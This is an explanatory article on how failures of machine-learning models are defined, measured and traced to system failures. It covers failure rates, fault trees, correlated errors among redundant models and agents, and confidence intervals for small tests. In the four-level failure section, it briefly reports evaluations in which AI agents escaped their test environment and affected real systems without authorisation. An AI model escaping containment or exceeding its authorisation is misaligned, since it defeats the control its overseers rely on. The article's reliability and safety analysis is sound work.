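# Failure in machine-learning models: how it is defined, measured and used as evidence

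## What counts as a failure of a machine-learning model

A machine-learning model is a function that a training program has fitted to examples. Given an input, such as a camera image, the model returns an output, such as the label "pedestrian" and a box around part of the image. Training adjusts the function's numbers until its outputs on the examples are close to the desired ones. The people who deploy the model also want correct outputs on inputs outside the examples, which no training method guarantees. Trained models therefore fail at some rate, and whoever relies on one has to decide what counts as a failure before anyone can measure how often it happens.

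A model failure is an output that violates the model's stated requirement for a given input. The model is usually part of a component, which also includes the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The component is part of a system, which also includes the people and everything else that act on the component's output. A system failure is a separate event in which the whole system does not perform its required function or causes harm.

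Machine learning was late to adopt distinctions of this kind. *Tutorial* (2019), an introduction to safe and reliable machine learning, described the field as lacking any framework for reasoning about failures. It drew on reliability engineering for one, a discipline applied to bridges and nuclear plants.

### Fault, error and failure

In computer engineering, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

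In the simplest case, from ordinary software, a programmer types "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". This fault lies dormant until some input reaches the line and activates it. A variable then holds a wrong value, which is the error. If the wrong value reaches the user, the service has failed, but often a later step overwrites the value or a redundant part of the system masks it first.

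A wrong prediction can be either a failure or a fault in this chain, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. A model's service is its output, so a wrong output is a failure of the model. For the braking software that receives that output, it is an external fault, which may or may not have further effects. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the failure of a component causes a fault in the system that contains it.

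The fault behind a wrong prediction is harder to identify. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) traces bugs in learned software to the program code, the software framework or the data, and adds that a wrong classification need not indicate a bug in the program, since no statistical model guarantees perfect accuracy. A detector can miss a child even if all its code is correct, perhaps because the training images included few children or the camera's resolution was too low. *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) sorts wrong predictions by source into mislabeling, representation, learner and boundary errors and proves that these four types cover every case. Assigning a particular miss to one of them still takes investigation, so the fault is a cause that someone has "adjudged or hypothesized".

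The terminology is also inconsistent. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error is a human action or an erroneous state that shows up in the software as a fault, and the fault can produce a failure. Machine-learning researchers use "error" for the wrong prediction itself, so what they call an "error rate" is a failure rate in the older terminology.

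### The failure rate

The failure rate of a model is the probability that it fails on an input drawn at random from those it meets in use. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that $x$ is the next input, and let $F(x)$ equal 1 if the model's output for $x$ breaks the requirement and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\lambda = \sum_x F(x)\,p(x).$$

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper on aircraft systems, defines a model's failure probability this way. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same quantity for classifiers, with an integral instead of the sum because it treats inputs as continuous.

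The distribution $p$ is the operational profile, and the failure rate depends on it as well as on the model. Suppose a model has four possible inputs, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and fails only on the last. Its failure rate is 0.05. If the same model is used where the last input makes up 40% of the traffic, its failure rate is 0.4. A failure rate is therefore incomplete without the operational profile it applies to.

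The operational profile differs from the operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as "paved roads, daylight, no snow". The profile describes how often particular conditions occur, for example how many of the images show dry asphalt at noon and how many show wet cobbles at five o'clock, so two towns can lie in the same domain and have quite different profiles.

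A model's failure rate is the value that the share of failures would approach over a very long run of inputs from the profile. The rate is a probability because chance determines which input arrives next, even if the model always responds to a given input in the same way. An image classifier that is not retrained, for example, returns the same output every time it receives the identical input, so if it misses a pedestrian in an image today, it will miss that pedestrian in the same image tomorrow.

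Guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities, as Pai explains, and call for a rigorous development process instead, while numerical targets apply to hardware. Reliability researchers, however, have long tested conventional software on inputs drawn from an operational profile, a practice that Dong and colleagues call established. The case for estimating a failure probability seems stronger for learned models, because nobody expects a careful process to eliminate every wrong output.

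Machine-learning theory arrives at the same quantity under another name. A loss function assigns a penalty to each output, and the 0/1 loss is the plainest one: a penalty of 1 for a wrong output, 0 for a right one. The generalization error of a model is its expected loss over the joint distribution $p(x,y)$ of inputs and correct outputs. With the 0/1 loss the penalty is just $F(x)$, so

$$\sum_{x,y} F(x)\,p(x,y) = \sum_x F(x)\sum_y p(x,y) = \sum_x F(x)\,p(x) = \lambda.$$

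The middle step moves $F(x)$ outside the sum over $y$, and the inner sum then equals $p(x)$. Pai proves this for classifiers with two classes, but the same steps work for any number of classes. They require each input to have exactly one right answer, since otherwise $F$ would not be a function of $x$ alone. Engineers can therefore use the share of wrong answers on a test set to estimate a failure probability, provided the test set resembles a draw from the operational profile.

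### One detector, several failure rates

The requirement determines $F$, which has so far been treated as given. The same set of outputs can therefore have very different failure rates under different requirements.

Suppose testers run an object detector on 1,000 images, each containing one object. Under one requirement, the detector only has to give the right class label. Under another, its predicted box has to overlap the true one well enough, which commonly means that the area the boxes share is at least half the area they cover together. Under a third, it only has to report every pedestrian as a pedestrian.

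| What the detector did | Images | Class label | Box overlap | Missed pedestrians only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, good box | 900 | pass | pass | pass |
| Right label, poor box | 60 | pass | fail | pass |
| Car labelled as truck, good box | 25 | fail | pass | pass |
| Pedestrian labelled as something else, good box | 10 | fail | pass | fail |
| Pedestrian not found at all | 5 | fail | fail | fail |
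| **Failure rate** | | **4.0%** | **6.5%** | **1.5%** |

Pai, working with a detector of runway signs, counts a hit only when the label is right and the box is good. By that definition, the failure rate here would be 10%. The rate also depends on the denominator. If 300 of the images show pedestrians, the 15 misses are 5% of those images, and a safety engineer would probably prefer that figure to 1.5% of all the images.

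A requirement for a car's pedestrian detector might count only missed pedestrians as failures. Dong and colleagues draw a similar line for traffic lights, treating a red light classified as green as safety-critical and other misclassifications as matters of performance. A requirement that counts only the dangerous mistake needs a second requirement that limits false alarms, because a detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would never fail the first one, but the car would never move.

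Sometimes the failure exposes a defect in the requirement. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, start from a relation that requirements engineers use: under assumptions $D$ about the environment, a built system $S$ should satisfy requirements $R$. A failure is a counterexample, a situation in which the system does not satisfy them. In a driving simulator, the team varied the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and crossing direction. An automated braking system failed to brake properly in some cases, including some with small children, people crossing from left to right, or bad weather. Engineers can respond to each such case by altering the system (for instance, by retraining the model or moving a threshold), restating the requirement, or redefining the operational design domain.

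Bennaceur and colleagues separate valid failures, which occur inside the domain, from spurious ones, which come from scenarios outside it and suggest that the assumptions were breached. In their example, extreme fog showed that the domain's boundary needed to be drawn more carefully. The distinction is useful because a test generator can produce scenes that no car will meet, but it can also be abused. Declaring fog out of scope removes every failure in fog from the count, so it is justified only if something prevents the car from driving in fog.

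### Doubtful labels and generated text

Computing $F$ also requires knowing the right answer. In test sets, the right answers come from labels, usually written by people, who make mistakes. Mislabeling is the first error type on Meek's list.

Labeling errors can greatly distort a measured failure rate. Suppose a two-class model is wrong on 1% of inputs, and annotators mislabel 2% of the test images, independently of the model's mistakes. The model and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on $0.01 \times 0.98 + 0.99 \times 0.02$, or 2.96%, of the images. The measured failure rate is almost three times the true rate, and two thirds of the recorded failures are labeling errors. This distortion grows as the model improves. The mistakes also may not be independent. A dim image may mislead the model and the annotator in the same way, and a real failure is then recorded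 as a success.

Ambiguity is a different problem because more careful annotation would not remove it. For example, seven out of ten annotators might label a distant figure half behind a bus as a pedestrian and three as a cyclist. That image has no single right answer, so the proof that the failure rate equals the expected 0/1 loss no longer applies. One option is to replace $F(x)$ with the share of annotators who disagree with the output, which is 0.3 for "pedestrian" and 0.7 for "cyclist". Even the best possible function then has a failure rate above zero. Another option is to write a requirement that accepts either label, which seems more sensible for a car that should stop for both.

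When a model generates text, more than one answer can be acceptable. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) applies the older definition directly, counting both semantically incorrect text and a service that users cannot reach as departures from correct service. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want definitions of failure to cover unacceptable processes as well as incorrect outcomes. If a language model writes out its reasoning and gives a correct answer after an invalid argument, they count that as a reasoning failure.

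An indicator that looks only at the final answer can miss a defect in the method. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but the same method turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong. The indicator would record a success for 16/64, even though any reader of the working could see the defect.

This rule needs care for two reasons. First, a large and varied test would catch the pupil anyway, through the other fractions, so judging the reasoning adds most where tests are few or where somebody will act on the intermediate steps. Second, the written steps may not be what produced the answer. Pan and colleagues accept that a fluent chain of reasoning can be a rationalisation after the fact. An unsound written argument is then certainly a defect in the text, but it is weaker evidence about how the model will do on the next question. It is a model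 failure only if the requirement covers the reasoning, as it surely should for a medical explanation that a doctor will read.

The same paper counts it as a success when a system finds its reasoning incomplete and abstains or passes the case to a person, though a plain accuracy score would mark this as a wrong answer. Here too, the requirement must be paired with another, because a model that declined every question would otherwise have a perfect record.

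### Whether robustness is separate from reliability

Once the requirement is fixed, failures to meet it can be classified by intent or by cause. An early scheme, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), sorts them by intent, into deliberate attacks and unintentional failures. *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) sorts them by cause, into lack of reliability and lack of robustness. It uses this division to formally define why models fail, and relates the definitions to engineering concepts and deployment settings.

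Reliability and robustness have standard meanings in engineering. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes its definitions from the US standards agency NIST. Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". CSET points out that this doesn't specify which circumstances are relevant, and the disagreement that follows is largely about which ones are.

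In the ordinary sense of these terms, a detector lacks reliability if it misses a child on a clear afternoon in the town it was built for, and lacks robustness if it finds the child in a clear image but misses the child once sleet covers the lens. Testers estimate a failure rate by drawing a random sample from the operational profile. They test robustness separately, by disturbing the inputs or changing the conditions and recording how well performance holds up. Robustness tests do not produce a probability of failure in use, because the testers chose the disturbances.

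Pai rejects the split, at least for safety. If a model breaks under a perturbed or abnormal input, Pai argues, the operational design domain and the input distribution were inadequately specified. Aviation already treats a lack of robustness in conventional software as an inadequacy in the requirements. On this view, sleet and other aberrant or limiting inputs belong in the domain from the start, with their proper weight in the profile, which leaves one failure rate to test against. Pai suggests dividing that rate into a part due to fragility and a part due to ordinary failure to generalize, but leaves open how to calculate the first.

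This view has the advantage of making someone responsible for failures in sleet. Under the two-way division, a manufacturer can report an excellent failure rate and classify the failures in sleet as a robustness problem, even though sleet is ordinary weather.

It can also hide severe failures that occur only in rare conditions. Suppose sleet covers the lens in one image out of 100,000 and the detector then misses half the pedestrians. Sleet adds only 0.000005 to the overall miss rate, and a random test of 10,000 images would contain no sleet about nine times in ten. A test designed around sleet would reveal the 50% miss rate in an afternoon. Even an engineer who agrees with Pai about where the blame lies therefore needs to run that test and report its result separately, because the effect of sleet is too small to notice in the overall rate.

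Attackers are even harder to account for in a failure rate, because they search for inputs on which $F(x)$ equals 1 and send those rather than drawing inputs from a profile. Records of past traffic can't provide a stable $p(x)$ for these inputs, and attackers will change them once the defenders adapt. A single failure rate seems inadequate for attacks, and robustness needs a separate measure.

Dong and colleagues take a third position, in which robustness is an ingredient of reliability. They look at a small region around an input and ask what share of the inputs in it, weighted by the operational profile, receive a given label. That share is their measure of robustness. But a classifier that outputs "dog" for everything is perfectly robust in this sense, and useless. Robustness supports a claim of reliability only when the label in question is the true one, a property they call astuteness.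 If small regions with probabilities $p_i$ and astuteness $a_i$ divide up the whole input space, the pieces add up:

$$1 - \lambda = \sum_i p_i\,a_i.$$

This works only if each region is small enough that every input in it has the same true label. Dong and colleagues rely on an earlier observation that, in real image datasets, the distance between images of different classes is much larger than the perturbations robustness researchers usually apply. The sum accounts for small changes to inputs the car already encounters, but it is less useful for sleet, which alters thousands of pixels at once and moves the image well outside any small region.

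Pai's argument is better for natural conditions that engineers can foresee and log, because somebody decided to leave them out of the profile. The separate category is justified for attackers and for conditions nobody thought of.

### Doubt about the rate and doubt about the case

Two uncertainties remain even when the requirement, the profile and the labels are settled, and they are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as percentages.

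Suppose testers show the pedestrian detector 200 independent images of pedestrians and it misses two, a measured miss rate of 1%. A detector with a true miss rate of 3% would still miss two or fewer about 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of exactly 1% would miss none about 13% of the time. If the testers took all 200 images on one sunny street, the measured rate would be even less reliable. Sample uncertainty is doubt about a measured failure rate because the test cases are few, dependent on one another or unrepresentative. Statisticians express the part that comes from small numbers as a confidence interval, a range of rates compatible with the test results.

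Prediction uncertainty is doubt about whether one particular output is right. Suppose a pedestrian detector in a car labels a grey shape by the kerb "pedestrian", with a confidence score of 0.6. The shape could be a person crouching to tie a shoe, or it could be a bin. Testing the detector on a million more images would let us estimate its miss rate very precisely, but it would not settle what this shape is. The score is informative only if outputs with a score of 0.6 are right about 60% of the time, a property called calibration. Checking calibration requires a test sample, so the result is subject to sample uncertainty.

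## How model errors become, or do not become, system failures

A model's failure rate does not by itself determine how often the surrounding system fails. Other parts of the system may catch a wrong output, and a system can do harm even when each of its parts meets its own requirement. Safety engineers trace the connection with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from one system failure to the combinations of events that could cause it.

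### Dividing a safety target with a fault tree

*Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in production, builds a fault tree for a driverless train. The failure at the top of the tree is a passenger trapped in a closing door. This happens if a human operator has overridden the safety systems, or if the vision model does not detect the passenger and the door's pressure sensor also fails. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins events that must all occur. A cut set is a set of basic events that together produce the failure. Engineers look for small cut sets, because few events are then enough to cause the failure, and add safeguards to enlarge them.

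Engineers can also add probabilities to the tree and use it to divide a safety target among components. Suppose the railway tolerates a trapped passenger in at most 2 of every million closings with someone in the doorway. The engineers allot one in a million to the override and one in a million to the vision model and sensor both failing. If the sensor fails in 1 closing in 10,000, the vision model can miss up to 1 passenger in 100, because 0.01 × 0.0001 is one in a million.

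In this calculation, adding probabilities under an OR gate never understates the total, even if the events are related. But multiplying them under an AND gate is correct only if the events are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the probability of the other. If the sensor failed only on passengers whom the vision model also missed, the double failure would occur in 1 closing in 10,000, a hundred times its allotted rate.

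If the sensor fails independently of the vision model, it detects 9,999 of every 10,000 passengers the model misses, so those 9,999 model failures do not become system failures.

A system can also fail when no component appears to have failed in isolation. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and carries out the wrong action.

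Whether the retrieval program failed depends on what it was required to do. It failed if it was supposed to return the current version, but probably not if its job was to find the document most relevant to the question. The language model reported the document faithfully, and the technician followed instructions. The system as a whole needed to use the current procedure, but nobody had assigned that requirement to any part of it. A fault tree built from component failures would omit this case, so its total would be too low even if every number in it were correct. *Planning for Mistakes* therefore advises engineers to include violated assumptions about the environment as events, and warns that fault trees are never really complete.

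### An aircraft braking system

Pai derives a failure target for a single image from a target for the aircraft. The system warns pilots taxiing toward a restricted area marked by a "No Entry" sign. A camera on the aircraft films the scene ahead, a neural network checks each image for the sign, and a post-processing step determines whether a sign is present. A controller then triggers the alert. The pilot's lookout remains the main safeguard, so the safety assessment classifies a faulty alert as a minor failure and allows one per 1,000 flight hours.

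In Pai's fault tree, three kinds of event can cause a faulty alert: a malfunction of the cockpit warning system, a malfunction of the braking controller (which includes wrong input from the sign detector), and a random hardware failure. Such trees normally cover only hardware failures, but Pai gives the sign detector, a learned component, its own failure probability. An earlier assessment of the same system allowed the detector 4 failures in 10,000 flights, then halved this because a four-hour flight involves two signs on average. The target is therefore at most 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

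The component has little time to meet this requirement. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft travels 46 metres during a pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The sign has to be detectable from 85 metres, which leaves the component about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. The detector examines 12 images in that time, and the post-processing step confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection, in any order. The component can therefore miss the sign in up to six images without failing. If it misses more, the alert fails too, because no later step can recover the sign.

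Let $p$ be the probability that the detector misses the sign in one image, and assume for now that the images are independent and share the same $p$. Any particular arrangement of $i$ misses and $12-i$ detections has probability $p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$, and there are $\binom{12}{i}$ such arrangements. The probability of seven or more misses is then

$$P(\text{no confirmation}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

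At $p = 0.124$, the terms for seven, eight and nine misses are 0.000184, 0.000016 and 0.000001. The rest are negligible, so the total is almost exactly the permitted 0.0002, and the highest tolerable miss rate per image is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which lowers the total to 0.00005, a quarter of the permitted value. On this calculation, an alert whose detector misses one image in ten fails about once in 20,000 operations.

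The result depends on the confirmation rule. By the same formula, a rule requiring only five detections would allow a miss rate of about 0.17, and one requiring seven would allow about 0.08. Requiring fewer detections also makes it easier for a few false detections to trigger an alert. Pai's calculation covers only scenes that contain a sign, and Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until they cover false detections.

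### Twelve images of the same sign

The images are not independent. If the 12 images are spread evenly over the 1.2 seconds, the aircraft moves only about a metre and a half in the tenth of a second between one image and the next. If low sun washes out the sign in the first image, it will probably still wash it out in the twelfth.

Work on cars supports this expectation. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that detection success is correlated over time because it depends largely on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. One of its examples is a distant black car, whose surface absorbs a lidar sensor's laser pulses. Persistence also affects safety. In the simulated drives of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), collisions depended much more on how long a car ahead went undetected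 at a stretch than on the overall detection rate. A car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if each gap was short.

The table keeps the miss rate per image at 0.1 and changes only how the misses fall.

| How the misses fall | Signs not confirmed | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every image | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| One sign in 100 missed in all 12 images, the others independently | 0.01 | 50 |
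| All 12 images succeed or fail together | 0.1 | 500 |
| Exactly 7 misses for 17% of signs, none for the rest | 0.17 | about 860 |

The last row shows the worst possible arrangement of misses. Seven misses defeat the confirmation rule just as twelve do, so a detector that fails on exactly seven images at a time causes the most system failures for a given number of misses. The case is artificial, but it shows that the system can fail more often than it would under total dependence.

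Very little dependence between images is enough to raise the failure rate to the target. Suppose that in a small share $c$ of approaches all 12 images succeed or fail together, and in the others they are independent. The failure rate is then roughly $0.1c + 0.00005$, which reaches 0.0002 when $c$ is 0.0015, or one approach in 670. The correlation between any two images, which is 0 for independent outcomes and 1 for identical ones, would also be only 0.0015. Taking more images would not help much, because the failure rate cannot fall below $0.1c$. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives the same kind of floor for majority votes among language models. It adds that the correlation alone does not determine the floor in general, since two patterns of failure with equal correlation can differ in how often a majority fails.

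Pai accepts that the images form a correlated series and that the binomial formula's assumption of independence is not met, but gives two reasons for using the formula anyway. First, the requirements meet the target by construction, and random behaviour lies between a detector that is always right and one that is always wrong, so any detector that satisfies the requirements will also meet the target. Second, the formula is used only to set the requirements, and engineers must still verify the finished component on realistic, dependent data.

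The requirements meet the target by construction only if the misses are independent. Every row of the table satisfies the limit of 0.1, but three of the four exceed the target by a factor of 50 or more. The limit is also not strictly necessary. A detector that missed every second image would have a miss rate of 0.5 but would always collect the six detections it needs. Without any assumption about dependence, guaranteeing the target would require a miss rate per image below about 0.00012, which is hardly realistic for an image detector.

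The second part is sound, provided that engineers verify the right requirement. Pai's list includes both the limit for single images and the target itself, fewer than 2 unconfirmed signs in 10,000 operations. Testing whole approaches against that target would expose all three bad rows of the table, while testing single images would miss them all, even if the images came from real approaches, because a detector that misses every image of one sign in ten still finds the sign in 90% of images. Testing whole approaches also takes much more work, because it requires many thousands of separate approaches, and each one yields 12 images but only one result. A team short of time would be tempted to check only the 0.1 limit for single images. That limit is best treated as a goal for designers, not as evidence that the aircraft system meets its target.

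*The missing link* (2021), a safety argument for perception software in automated cars, addresses the problem earlier, when engineers set the requirements. It divides driving into conditions and calls for a separate formula for each, linking errors in single frames to errors over a sequence. In its example, a car turning left misjudges an oncoming vehicle's speed because it misplaces the vehicle in several consecutive frames. If rain causes the errors, the paper treats them as independent, so five consecutive errors at a rate of 0.1 per frame have a probability of 0.00001. If the vehicle's reflective paint causes them, the errors persist from frame to frame, and the probability could be close to 0.1.

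This approach also counts only errors that could lead to a crash. It multiplies three quantities: how often the hazardous situation arises, how often the dangerous pattern of errors occurs in it, and how often a crash follows. If the model misplaces a vehicle in an empty car park, that error therefore uses none of the risk budget. Someone still has to identify the conditions that make errors persist, and the approach would understate the risk if they missed one.

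### Redundant models that share their mistakes

A common remedy for an unreliable part is to add a second one. This works well for hardware such as train axles, which break largely independently of one another. Copies of one model, however, typically return the same outputs, as *Planning for Mistakes* points out. Even models trained separately on the same data often make similar mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity to separate the two sources of joint failure. If two models fail with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, then

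$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the product of the two models' failure rates, which an engineer would compute for an AND gate. Suppose each model fails on 10% of inputs, with a correlation of 0.5 between their failures. The product is 1%, but the models fail together on 5.5% of inputs. If each failure rate drops to 1% and the correlation stays the same, the product falls to 0.01% and the joint failure rate to about 0.5%. The product therefore underestimates the joint failure rate by a factor of 5.5 before the improvement and about 50 after it.

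Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, can also share failures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another and a fixed program scored the results. When both agents used the same model, one failed on 39.4% of missions and the other on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. In 90% of the missions where at least one agent failed, both did.

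The agents may fail together partly because of the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent spoils the second agent's input. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern when the agents received the task separately and never saw each other's work. Using a model from a different company for one agent reduced the association but did not remove it. Both agents still failed on 33% of missions, compared with the 14% expected if their failures were independent.

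The same dependence helps when a system needs every component to succeed. In the experiment with one shared model, both agents succeeded on 60% of missions, whereas multiplying their success rates predicts 38%. Their failures tended to occur on the same missions, so there were more missions on which neither failed. Treating failures as independent therefore underestimates how often a chain of steps will succeed, although it overestimates how much a backup will help.

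Copies of a more accurate model are not necessarily better backups for one another. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had language models infer the hidden intentions of teammates in cooperative tasks, with three copies of a model observing each teammate. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that all three copies misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%, whereas it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15% if the copies' errors were independent. The errors that better models avoided were mostly ones that the other copies would have caught anyway.

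Choosing a second model from another family seems to reduce shared errors less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models to judge a fixed set of claims and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false one. With one method of reading a model's judgment from its internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second method, pairs from different families did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The product of the two models' individual error rates accounts for about half of the joint error. Joint error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so the second model's accuracy probably matters more than who made it.

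Voting among several models has the same limit. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models were each right about 82% of the time, and a majority vote would have been right 91% of the time if their errors were independent. The vote gained only about one percentage point because the errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. A vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. Weaker models outvoting the best one may explain some of that gap, but when models failed, they also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

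Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No scheme that selects one of the models' answers can be right on those 17 problems. Because there are so few of them, the 5.2% estimate has a wide margin, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate it, since a wrong key would mark every correct model as failing.

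Redundancy can still be useful despite these results, but engineers have to measure the joint failure rate on shared inputs instead of calculating it from the separate rates. They can also use the measured dependence to choose the voting rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) does this with votes from 28 language models, selecting how many approvals to require when wrongly accepting an answer and wrongly rejecting one are not equally harmful.

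Redundancy works best when the parts depend on different evidence. The train's pressure sensor complements its vision model because darkness and glare don't affect the sensor. But a scarf caught in the door might be too thin to show on camera and too soft for the sensor to register, so tests of the two together should include such objects.

### Four levels of failure

Fault trees start with a chosen system failure. Pan and colleagues offer a complementary scheme for finding where a failure arose. Its four levels range from the model to the organisation around it.

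| Level | Typical failures | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | Wrong prediction, unsupported text, slow response, faulty retrieval | Validation, calibration, monitoring for changes in the data |
| 2. Operational loop | Wrong tool, outdated memory, skipped check, endless retries, asking for help too late | Validators, rollback, referral to a person |
| 3. Agentic conduct | Actions that breach authorisation, privacy, honesty or oversight | Minimal permissions, independent approval of actions, a kill switch |
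| 4. Network and governance | Errors that spread between agents, information lost in handoffs, agents that fail together | Independent verification, preserved dissent, automatic interruption |

Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. An agent fails at Level 2 if it skips a required check, even if its action turns out to be permitted, and at Level 3 if it completes every check but then reads files outside its authorisation. Correlated failure among agents built on the same model belongs to Level 4, because it is a property of the group that inspecting a single agent would not reveal.

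The closest quantitative counterpart to the scheme's Level 4 is a driving simulation that Pan and colleagues review. Researchers injected errors into a car's modules for 2D detection, 3D detection and localisation. A statistical model in which an error in one module raises the others' error rates fitted the results better than models that treated each module separately.

A single incident can involve every level. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents escaped their test environment. An agent found a way out (Level 1), continued past the intended boundary (Level 2) and affected real systems without authorisation (Level 3), while the people running the test had too little oversight of the environment (Level 4).

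The maintenance assistant's failure could also be classified at several levels. Engineers might blame the retrieval program for returning an old document, the operating loop for not checking the document's date, or the organisation for leaving superseded procedures in the archive. The scheme is useful in practice mainly because each diagnosis suggests a different repair. But one incident can count as a failure at several levels, so the counts for the four levels can add up to more than the number of incidents and cannot be used as a system failure rate.

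## Estimating a failure rate from a limited sample

Testers cannot observe a failure rate directly. They count failures, and another sample of the same size would probably give a different count. Suppose they draw $n$ inputs independently from the operational profile, and the model has failure rate $\lambda$. The number of failures $K$ then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}\lambda^k(1-\lambda)^{n-k}.$$

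The natural estimate of $\lambda$ is the observed share of failures, $\hat\lambda = k/n$. It relies on independent inputs, the right profile and correct labels. Even when these conditions hold, a small $n$ leaves considerable uncertainty about $\lambda$.

### Four intervals for one small test

The pedestrian detector that missed 2 of 200 pedestrians has a measured miss rate of 1%. Statisticians have several ways to calculate a range around that figure.

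A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, if testers repeated the whole test many times, would capture the true rate in about 95% of the repetitions. The share it really captures is its coverage. The best-known procedure relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal distribution more and more closely as their number grows. It gives

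$$\hat\lambda \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat\lambda(1-\hat\lambda)/n},$$

where the square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

The Wilson interval uses the same approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It contains every $\lambda$ for which $(\hat\lambda-\lambda)^2 \le 1.96^2\,\lambda(1-\lambda)/n$. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer misses have a 2.5% probability, and its lower limit is the rate at which two or more misses have that probability.

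A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believes about $\lambda$ before the test. If the prior treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution after $k$ failures in $n$ tests is a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$. The middle 95% of this distribution is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior and the test results. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

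| Method | 95% interval for 2 misses in 200 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.38% to 2.38% |
| Wilson | 0.27% to 3.57% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.12% to 3.57% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.31% to 3.55% |

The last three methods give nearly the same upper limit, which matters most for safety. The normal approximation's interval includes impossible negative miss rates and excludes 3%, which the other three intervals include. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for every possible rate, which makes its interval wider.

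The normal approximation is least accurate when failures are rare. If the true miss rate is 1%, a test of 200 images produces no misses about 13% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval has zero width. Mainly for this reason, the 95% interval for such a test contains the true rate only about 86% of the time.

### Error bars on benchmark scores

Developers usually compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and often publish the scores without a confidence interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a sample from a much larger imagined population and recommends printing the standard error beneath each score. For example, HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has 164 problems, so a score of 84% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points and a 95% interval about 11 points wide.

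Miller calculates standard errors from the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised benchmarks are too small for this method. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models with a known true accuracy, and checked how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed answers, also fell short of 95%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even in the smaller tests. On a real benchmark of 20 tool-use tasks, some intervals based on the theorem extended past 100% and others had zero width.

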